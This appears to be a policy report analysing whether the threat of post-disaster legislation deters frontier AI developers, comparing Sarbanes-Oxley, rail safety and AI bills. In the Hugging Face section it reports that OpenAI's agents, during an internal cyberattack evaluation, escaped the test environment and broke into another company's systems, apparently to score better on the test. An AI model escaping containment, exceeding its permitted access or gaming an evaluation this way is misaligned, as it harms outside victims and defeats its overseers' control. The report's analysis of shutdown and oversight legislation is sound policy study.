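Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts and losses through fraudulent accounting, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Many of its employees lost their jobs and retirement savings. The House held its first hearing that month and passed a bill in April 2002. The Senate made little progress until June, when the telecommunications giant WorldCom also admitted an enormous accounting fraud. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

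Congress could move that fast partly because it had little to invent. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) shows that reformers had long been promoting many of the act's main provisions. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting as early as the 1970s, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued the idea again in 1999 and 2000. Campaigners for other causes also took advantage of the scandal. A campaign finance law that had stalled before Enron's collapse passed after it, though nobody alleged that Enron's political donations had caused the bankruptcy.

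The usual opponents were also too weak to resist. Romano argues that the collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, politically weakened business and the accounting profession. The stock market was falling and the midterm elections were a few months away. Gallup found that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business fell from 28% in June 2001 to 20% a year later. Republicans who would normally have sided with business had little to gain from it that summer.

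On 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train overheated and failed near East Palestine, Ohio. According to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*, 38 cars derailed, eleven of them carrying hazardous materials. Days later, officials had toxic chemicals from five tank cars released and burned, and a dark cloud hung over the town.

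The remedy was fairly obvious too. The train had passed three trackside heat detectors, which recorded the bearing getting hotter, but company policy did not require the crew to stop until it was too late. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* explains that federal rules do not require railroads to use these detectors. Senators Sherrod Brown and J. D. Vance introduced a bill within a month, and Representative Chris Deluzio, whose district borders East Palestine, introduced a House version on 21 March. The current version would raise fines and require two-person crews and a detector every 15 miles on average, compared with every 25 miles now, according to the Office of Congressman Chris Deluzio's *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His ‘Railway Safety Act’ Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill*.

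By September 2023, Deluzio was saying the bill had enough Republican cosponsors to pass the House if every Democrat voted for it. House leaders never brought it to a vote. That Congress did not pass the bill, and the next one very probably won't either.

The bill had its best chance in May 2026. President Trump endorsed it while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026), and a House committee voted 54–11 to add it to a $580 billion highway bill. The rail industry had fought the rail bill, which would permanently require two-person crews. In response to the vote, the head of the industry's trade association said that rail provisions should be "targeted", according to Lester's *Association of American Railroads (AAR) Comments On Proposed Railway Safety Act*.

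Then the highway bill stalled. Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026) described disputes over highway funding and a Senate calendar full of national security business. Ogozalek and Marquette's *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (2026) reported that in July Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the committees involved, was leaning against adding rail safety to a temporary extension of highway programmes. By early December the full House had still not voted on the bill. In the trucking magazine Land Line, *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* predicted another extension, which would leave the long-term bill to the Congress that convenes on 3 January 2027.

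The rail bill could still pass. Democrats will control both chambers in January, and *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats* (Datoc and Sivak, 2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is preparing to lead the Commerce Committee again, calls it "absolutely" a priority. But the highway bill that carried it may not come back. *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026), written on behalf of a transport campaign group, argues for discarding the highway bill. Troy Nehls, the Republican who proposed the amendment with Deluzio, is leaving Congress.

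East Palestine had a bill, a culprit and a striking image, and two elections have passed since the derailment, so the lack of any of these probably does not explain the different outcome. But the opponents were in a much stronger position. Norfolk Southern was disgraced, but the other railroads were not, and the industry stayed united against the two-person crew rule. There was also no second derailment of the same kind to renew the pressure for a law, as WorldCom did in accounting. The 737 MAX law also followed a second crash, and several more tankers spilled oil while Congress was working on the Oil Pollution Act. A repetition makes it harder for an industry to blame one bad company, though two cases are too few to show which factor mattered most.

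Economic dependence is harder to assess. In December 2022, two months before the derailment, Congress had imposed a labour contract on railroad workers to prevent a strike, after the industry estimated that a shutdown would cost $2 billion a day. But the bill's requirements for heat detectors and a second crew member would not have stopped the trains, so dependence may explain why nobody proposed closing the railroads, but not why Congress failed to pass the bill. The economy depends even more on public companies, and Congress still regulated them in 2002 because they could pay for better audits and keep operating.

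Frontier developers could be in either position. They compete fiercely, and one might support a law that hurt its rivals more than itself. If a single company caused an accident, the others could present that company as an exception. If several companies had similar accidents within a few months, that defence would fail, and their lobbyists might have as little influence as the accountants had in 2002.

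### Haste and dilution

Even if Congress passes a law after a disaster, two groups of critics give reasons to doubt that it will do what its supporters intended. Legislators may write it badly, or they and the regulators may later weaken it.

Romano makes the first argument about Sarbanes-Oxley, which she calls emergency legislation passed with limited debate "during a media frenzy". The Senate adopted a ban on company loans to executives without discussing it on the floor, although both chambers' bills had originally required only disclosure of such loans. Her most serious charge is that legislators overlooked or ignored studies in accounting and finance that already suggested the act's corporate governance rules would do little for investors. She proposes turning the mandates into default rules that companies could opt out of.

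Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, agrees that the act was unevenly drafted and that Congress did not examine it in the usual way. But he thinks it appears to have improved corporate governance, and that critics attacked it so fiercely partly because academics believed markets and competition between states were already producing good corporate law. He wrote that there was not yet definitive evidence on whether the costs of some provisions exceeded their benefits. The two scholars disagree less about how Congress behaved than about what the rules achieved, and a law made in haste can still be useful.

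The claim about AI developers depends less on whether a hasty law works well than on whether it is costly and whether a company can foresee what it will contain. If Congress takes its remedies from old proposals, as Romano's account suggests, a developer can read today's bills to get some idea of what would follow an accident. But these remedies may have little to do with the accident's cause. Being careful in the area that failed would then reduce a company's eventual burden only if it prevented the accident altogether.

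John Coffee, a securities law scholar, makes the second argument in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), about the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He describes a "regulatory sine curve", in which regulation intensifies after a crisis and then slackens. Angry voters are numerous but poorly organized, and they lose interest. The affected companies are few, well funded and always interested, so they win back much of what they lost while agencies write the detailed rules or when Congress revisits the statute. Coffee thinks only a crisis can overcome the industry's normal advantage, so reformers who wait for calm may get nothing.

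The table contains several examples of the decline he describes. Sarbanes-Oxley required auditors to check companies' internal controls, but Congress exempted smaller companies in 2010 and many newly listed ones in 2012. The 737 MAX case is more striking because the relief went to the company that had caused the harm. The 2020 law set a two-year deadline, after which regulators could certify new airliners only if they had a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 in time, and in December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for them while requiring other safety improvements.

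Some severe laws are not diluted. The 1938 drug act grew stronger, and tankers did change to double hulls. A rule seems more likely to last when companies have already paid to comply, or when an agency has staff to enforce it. A company weighing the threat of a future law should still allow for the possibility that the harshest version will last only a few years. If a licensing law would cost a developer $10 billion a year, the threat is $30 billion if the developer expects the industry to get the law removed after three years, and $100 billion if it expects the law to last ten.

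### Rescue in place of punishment

A government might also respond to a disaster by helping the industry. Many other businesses fail when banks, airlines or power companies do, so a government that would like to punish these companies may lend them money instead. A company that expects public help after a disaster has less reason to prevent one, a problem economists call charity hazard.

Trout thinks a government would help a frontier AI developer after an accident only if the accident was large enough to trigger an emergency response and the government regarded the industry as critical to the economy or national security. He considers the first condition satisfied, given the catastrophes that experts warn about, and the second increasingly likely. Besides bailing out a bankrupt company, a government could pay to contain the damage, compensate the victims, or give the developer favourable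 loans and contracts to speed its recovery.

Past practice is mixed. Trout looked briefly at *Deepwater Horizon* and found that public charity was quite limited. BP relied on the government's emergency services and funds at first, but the government may ultimately have recovered the money. The United States could do without BP's drilling in the Gulf more easily than it could have done without its largest banks in 2008. An AI developer whose models ran hospitals, military systems and much of the country's software would be more like the banks in this respect.

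Trout also points out that expecting a rescue and expecting a regulatory backlash are, to an extent, mutually exclusive. The more confident a developer is that the government will protect it, the less it has to fear from severe law. This makes it hard to argue both that AI companies are so important that governments will always protect them and that fear of severe law keeps them careful.

Governments sometimes rescue an industry and also regulate it more strictly. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue fund for the financial system in October 2008 and passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulated banks much more strictly, in July 2010. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave airlines grants and loan guarantees within two weeks and transferred airport screening to a federal agency within three months. The public tends to resent company rescues, and this resentment can help a stricter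 law pass. A developer might therefore expect to survive a disaster with public help and then spend the next decade under close supervision.

Even a moderate chance of rescue weakens the incentive, though. Suppose the same invented developer still sees a 50% chance that an accident would bring a law costing it $50 billion, but also sees a 30% chance of a rescue worth $20 billion instead, and a 20% chance of neither. Its expected loss from the government's response falls from $25 billion to $19 billion, so a precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $19 million to it. If the developer becomes a little more confident of its importance and shifts ten percentage points from the law to the rescue, the same precaution is worth $12 million.

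## What laws have AI incidents brought so far?

Deaths linked to chatbots and a wave of sexual deepfakes have led to new laws in California, Washington and the European Union. These laws are narrow, and a frontier developer can comply with them without slowing its work much. A more alarming incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computer systems. Members of Congress then promoted a long list of bills, some drafted before the break-in, but Congress had enacted none by early December. No AI disaster of the kind the claim concerns has happened yet, so these events only partly test the premise that severe law would follow one.

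### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend or partner. His mother sued its developer, Character.AI, that October. In January 2025, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 to regulate such chatbots. While the legislature was considering the bill, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, about twenty months after Setzer's death, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

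The law requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. If a company knows a user is a child, its chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

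Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have allowed children to use companion chatbots only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said it might lead to a total ban on children's use of these products. So the deaths of identifiable children, and their parents' public testimony, were enough to get the milder bill enacted in the state where many of the companies are based, but not the stricter one.

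### Sexual deepfakes

Congress has passed one law on an AI harm of this kind, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. Its campaigners included a Texas girl whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her in 2023, when she was 14. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid complaint. It requires little of the companies that train the AI models.

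A much larger scandal followed around New Year 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexual images of women and children on a mass scale. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes investigations abroad and renewed pressure on American lawmakers. In January 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or share such images, and sent it to the House. The Senate had also passed a version in 2024, after fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, but the House never voted on it.

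The European Union went further by regulating the AI systems themselves. It amended its AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices.

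That is a severe penalty, but it applies to a use of AI that most developers can easily give up. The law that introduced the ban also relaxed other rules. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A developer that expected the Grok scandal to bring stricter European regulation of AI in general would have been wrong.

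These were fairly easy cases for legislators because the victims were sympathetic, hardly anyone defended the conduct, and the remedies did not threaten the industry's growth. The cases are evidence that harm from AI can lead to new laws within a year or two, but not that it leads to the kind of law a frontier developer would delay a model to avoid.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could carry out advanced cyberattacks, with some of their normal restrictions reduced. The models were acting as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks with little human supervision. They got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were apparently trying to do better on the test.

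Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. The harm was limited, and nobody died. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, and that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models, its datasets or its software supply chain. Hugging Face's own security team and agents detected and stopped the activity, according to OpenAI's statement in CFO Dive.

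This accident was very small compared with the past disasters that brought strict laws. Birkland's work would also predict a weak response to an accident with so little visible damage. It frightened people because a leading company had lost control of its own models during a safety-related test, and the models had attacked somebody else. There were more such incidents that summer. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) mentions other tests in which agents took unauthorized actions.

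### The response in Washington

On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, House members introduced two major bills. Other proposals followed in the autumn, and senators revived an older one.

| Proposal | Origin | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | 2025 | Create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Not enacted |
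| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Draft of June 2026, introduced 23 July | Require safety plans, outside audits and incident reports, and allow emergency orders | In committee, with one sponsor rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Draft of 13 July, introduced 23 July | Require a means of shutting models down and let the government order its use | In committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | September | Set security standards for AI agents, voluntary for most organizations | Not enacted |
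| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Not enacted |
| Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune talks | September | Produce a bipartisan Senate safety bill | No law |
| American AI Security Act | Announced in September, introduced 10 November | Require an NSA review before release | In committee |

Congress came up with little of this legislation in response to the break-in, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited Hugging Face when they announced the AI Kill Switch Act, but their draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies knew of the intrusion. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, grew out of a 269-page draft they had released on 4 June. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett,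 2026) reports that the draft already included twice-yearly audits, incident reports and fines of up to $1 million a day. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their bill the year before.

The break-in prompted new proposals and calls for votes in Congress. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and hoped for a committee vote in September, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler wrote the Stop Rogue AI Act with the break-in in mind. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill in a letter arguing that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do to computer networks. Hawley also told OpenAI that he planned an investigation, calling its conduct "reckless". Unlike a new law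 for the whole industry, a Senate investigation penalizes the specific company that caused the accident.

A researcher's resignation seems to have been the main motive for the most promising talks. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were negotiating a safety bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader. People close to the talks called the bill the only realistic chance of AI safety legislation before the midterm elections. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that the talks were largely motivated by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. If the report is right, his resignation moved the Senate's leaders more than an actual intrusion had.

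The opposition came from President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. When the break-in became public, a White House official told Reuters that Trump's chief technology adviser was monitoring the situation (*White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). By mid-September the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower development, and Trump dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The House then recessed until after the elections.

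*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills on subjects such as research and education, which contained most of the June package. None had reached the House floor by 17 September. The safety rules were in the FRONTIER Act, which went to a different committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December.

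The White House produced a voluntary agreement instead of a law. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it in a headline as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The government chose self-regulation, the lowest level of Ayres and Braithwaite's second pyramid.

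The accord could be the first step up that pyramid, if companies break their promises and the government responds with something stronger. It could also make a statute less likely by letting politicians claim they have dealt with the problem. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory depends on somebody checking whether self-regulation has failed, and the accord gives the public no obvious way to tell.

### The midterms and the months after them

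The elections on 3 November changed the prospects for legislation in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with a few undecided, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

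It is hard to tell how many of those voters cared about safety, because the poll asked about AI and data centres together. Someone angry about an electricity bill or noise from a nearby data centre would have given the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of AI. The ballot measures suggest that local complaints were strong.

Meanwhile, Lieu wanted the outgoing Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee eight days later.

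The FRONTIER Act was, if anything, moving away from a quick vote. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill was becoming stricter because Democrats had won. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that it would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte, the bill's leading Republican, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

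A crowded calendar cannot be the whole reason that the AI safety bills stalled, because Congress passed other large bills in these weeks. On 1 December the House voted 249–176 for a nearly 500-page overhaul of federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects and sent it to Trump, who had said he would sign it, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). Senators had introduced that bill only in September. It had support from business, most Republicans and the president, while the AI safety bills lacked the president's support. The leaders of both House parties had also backed adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill after a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China.

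### How severe are the bills?

The prospect of a new law can restrain developers only if they would dread that law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) allows fines that seem large: up to $2 million for each day of a violation (about $730 million a year) and up to $20 million for each day that a company defies an emergency order ($7.3 billion a year).

The smallest company covered by the bill would have annual revenue of $500 million from its AI system, and the ordinary maximum fine would exceed that. For a developer that earned $40 billion a year, the same fine would be less than 2% of revenue. A company that complied would avoid the fine but would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and maintain a working way to shut down its models, both of which a large developer could do cheaply.

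The invented developer with $40 billion in revenue earns about $110 million a day, so if the government ordered it to shut everything down, paying the $20 million fine would cost less than obeying. In the worst case, the fine alone would not make the developer obey, though the Attorney General could also go to court. The FRONTIER Act deals with this problem more directly. Breaking an emergency order would bring civil fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The threat of prosecution would probably deter executives who could treat a fine as a business expense.

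The rest of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is demanding but familiar. Large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether their precautions were adequate, with a report at least every six months. These duties would also cover models that a company uses only internally. For most of these duties, the fine would be up to $1 million per violation per day.

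The act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model, a power that access-only testing does not provide, but only if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means roughly a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer could seek an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, so the act would also limit what the government could do.

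Neither bill would cost a developer anywhere near the $50 billion loss in the example from the first part of this report. The hypothetical developer in that example would have to go without revenue for about fifteen months to lose that much. Under these bills, it would probably have to pay auditors and lawyers, accept some delay, and face a small chance of an order temporarily keeping one model off the market.

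The American AI Security Act might cost more in practice, because its review could delay a release by 30 or 60 days. At a crucial moment, that delay could cost a company billions if a rival deployed first, though the law would also delay the rival, reducing the loss.

A few proposals would hurt developers far more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to oversee it. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorization, which OpenAI's agents arguably showed in July. Other bills would let victims of hacking sue the companies that develop or operate AI agents, and that liability has no fixed limit. If developers fear a law, it is more likely to be one of these than the AI Kill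 Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act, but the harsher bills would also be harder to pass.

### Would the Kill Switch Act cover the break-in?

The AI Kill Switch Act may apply to the Hugging Face break-in that its sponsors used to promote it. The government could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage, and the break-in did neither. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. This kind has no minimum amount of harm, and the break-in seems to fit it.

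But the definition counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the break-in might not qualify for a shutdown order, since OpenAI was running an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast also questions whether the bill would apply, because it covers systems that companies offer to others and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

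A government lawyer would reply to the first doubt that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was plainly not controlled once the agents were inside another company's systems. On that reading, the exclusion covers a test only while it stays in a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyer would answer that "other structured testing" is a separate phrase that the bill doesn't define, and that the whole episode was part of a test with a set task and a score. A court might accept either argument. The sponsors could settle the question with one sentence, but they have good reason to keep some exclusion, because companies will run fewer dangerous tests if every alarming result can bring a shutdown order.

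The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule has no such gap. It lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident without excluding tests, though it excludes some tests from a neighbouring item on deceptive models. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Secretary would have needed evidence of imminent harm far greater than what Hugging Face suffered.

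Romano argued that in Sarbanes-Oxley, Congress used a scandal to pass remedies that reformers already had, whether or not they fitted the problem. Congress could do the same with the AI Kill Switch Act. A developer that expected this bill to become law after an accident would have a reason to control its public products but a weaker reason to contain its internal tests, even though much of the danger now arises inside the companies, before any release.

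### What can we infer from the lack of a statute?

A sceptic can point out that OpenAI lost control of its agents, they attacked another company, and about four and a half months later OpenAI still faced no new federal law. Conditions for passing one were unusually favourable. Bills were ready, several with sponsors from both parties. Further incidents kept the subject in the news, and OpenAI was urging Congress to pass mandatory safety rules. California passed laws on auditing in September, but in Washington the result was a voluntary accord. A developer might well conclude that it could get through a serious accident with only some bad publicity and a few hearings.

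The other interpretation is that an AI system that killed a thousand people would surely provoke a stronger political response. The break-in killed nobody and exposed a limited amount of data, but it still gave the sponsors of existing drafts a new argument, helped to prompt the Stop Rogue AI Act and led a senator to plan an investigation. The drafts are also further along than they were in July. In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to advise Congress quickly whenever an AI system malfunctions. After a disaster, legislators would already have drafts with sponsors, and a group of colleagues ready to explain them.

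Four and a half months is too short to settle whether a real AI disaster would bring severe law. Congress took eight months to respond to Enron and seventeen to respond to the *Exxon Valdez*. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a disaster would bring severe law. She might guess that the chance of seeing no statute this soon after a break-in without deaths was 90% if she is right about disasters bringing severe law, and 97% if she is wrong. On those invented figures, seeing no statute should lower her confidence only from 50% to about 48%.

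The number of bills should not sway her much either. Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills in a typical two-year term and enact a few hundred at most. A member can easily introduce a bill after a frightening news story. Support from party leaders is a stronger sign that a bill will pass, as is a sponsor's willingness to make concessions to win the other party's votes. The two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were moving further apart on it.

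The next Congress will provide better evidence. If Trump still opposes binding rules, supporters will need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. If every seat is filled, every member votes and every Democrat votes in favour, that would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Supporters would need four Republican senators just to overcome a filibuster, the Senate's usual means of blocking a bill. A disaster would therefore have to change the minds of the president or many Republicans in Congress, and too few Republicans changed their minds after the break-in.

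Solender, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), calls crises the most common occasions for cooperation between the parties and gives the 2022 gun safety law as one example. Congress passed it about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. It was the first major federal gun law in decades, despite many earlier massacres, and it was modest because its sponsors needed Republican votes. An AI disaster with many deaths could likewise turn one of the pending bills into law within weeks, probably in a version that the industry could accept.

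## Do developers and investors expect such a law?

At least one frontier developer has told investors in writing that an AI accident could bring sweeping regulation of the whole industry. Developers have clearly thought about such a law, but it is much harder to tell how likely they think it is or whether they fear it. The executive whose views on the subject circulate most widely apparently hopes for such a law. Investors in other industries have marked down whole groups of companies because of one company's accident, but only after it happened.

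The evidence from AI companies varies a lot in quality. A company's published words are first-hand evidence, a journalist's account of what executives think is reported evidence, and a private remark that somebody else passes on is hearsay.

### What Anthropic has put in writing

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, which describes an American company's business and risks before it sells shares to the public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the industry's reputation, anger the public and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". Anthropic added that this could hurt its business even if its own models had not caused the harm.

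This is the best first-hand evidence that a developer expects severe law after a disaster and recognizes that the law would be a shared penalty. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic wrote that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could make safety incidents and "regulatory intervention" more likely.

The filing is much weaker evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks such a law is. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its S-1, while listing an unlikely one has almost no downside. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing and 38 of the more than 250 in SpaceX's. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic also warned about keeping key staff,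 finding enough computing power and depending on a few large customers. It told investors only that a sweeping response "could" follow an accident.

Other parts of the filing suggest that fear of regulation has not changed Anthropic's plans much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. By his account, Anthropic also claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. He thinks the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps to sound like a normal business. If so, Anthropic may privately expect worse outcomes than the filing describes.

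Other companies' filings contain milder versions of the same warning. Microsoft's annual report for 2024 says poor AI practices, at Microsoft or elsewhere, could lead to incidents that make people less willing to accept AI.

Anthropic made a fuller argument to governments two years before its S-1, in *The Case for Targeted Regulation* (31 October 2024), which urged them to act within eighteen months. It argued that narrow rules could reduce catastrophic risks without stopping progress, but that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress and failed to prevent the risks. Romano made much the same complaint about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

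This evidence is also first-hand, but it was written to persuade legislators, who are more likely to act early if they think the alternative is worse. Anthropic also predicted a bad law rather than a ruinous one. A developer that expects a bad law has a reason to want good rules soon, but not necessarily a reason to test its next model more carefully.

The eighteen months ended in April 2026 without a federal law of the kind Anthropic wanted. California had passed a state law of that kind, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Anthropic endorsed it, saying it would formalize practices that many frontier developers already followed. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for further legislation that defined catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. Anthropic could therefore obey the early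 law it preferred with little change to its practices. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls SB 53 far weaker than SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### The chief executive who would welcome regulation

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has often described a private conversation with the head of an AI company, whom he won't name. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell said this executive thinks the companies are in an arms race that none of them can leave. The executive believes only government regulation could stop the race, and doesn't expect it "unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster".

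In February 2026, Russell said one chief executive had called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Russell later told the story to Gilman, who explains in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the executive thinks that without such a disaster, governments won't act until something larger and irreversible happens.

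All of this is hearsay. The several outlets that carried the story all rely on Russell, who wants strict regulation himself and is describing what one man said in private. Gilman overstates the evidence when he writes that "the industry's own leadership" has reached this conclusion.

In the 2025 interview, the executive thinks there will be no effective regulation without a disaster, but in the 2026 version he thinks a disaster would bring regulation. Someone who had watched Congress for a few years might easily believe the first prediction and doubt the second, but only the second supports the claim that developers expect severe law.

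If the 2026 version is accurate, it supports the premise that developers expect such a law, but it makes it harder to believe the next premise, that the expectation improves their conduct. In the inequality *r* × *q* × *L* > *c*, *L* is what the law would cost the developer. This executive thinks the law would also release his company from a race he considers terribly dangerous. If compliance would cost $50 billion, but he would pay $60 billion to end the race, then *L* is minus $10 billion for him, and the prospect of the law gives him no reason to buy extra testing.

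He called a disaster the best case only in comparison with something worse. He would still have strong reasons to prevent one, because thousands of people might die and his company might not survive having caused it. But he would have those reasons even if no legislature ever passed another law, so they don't support the claim.

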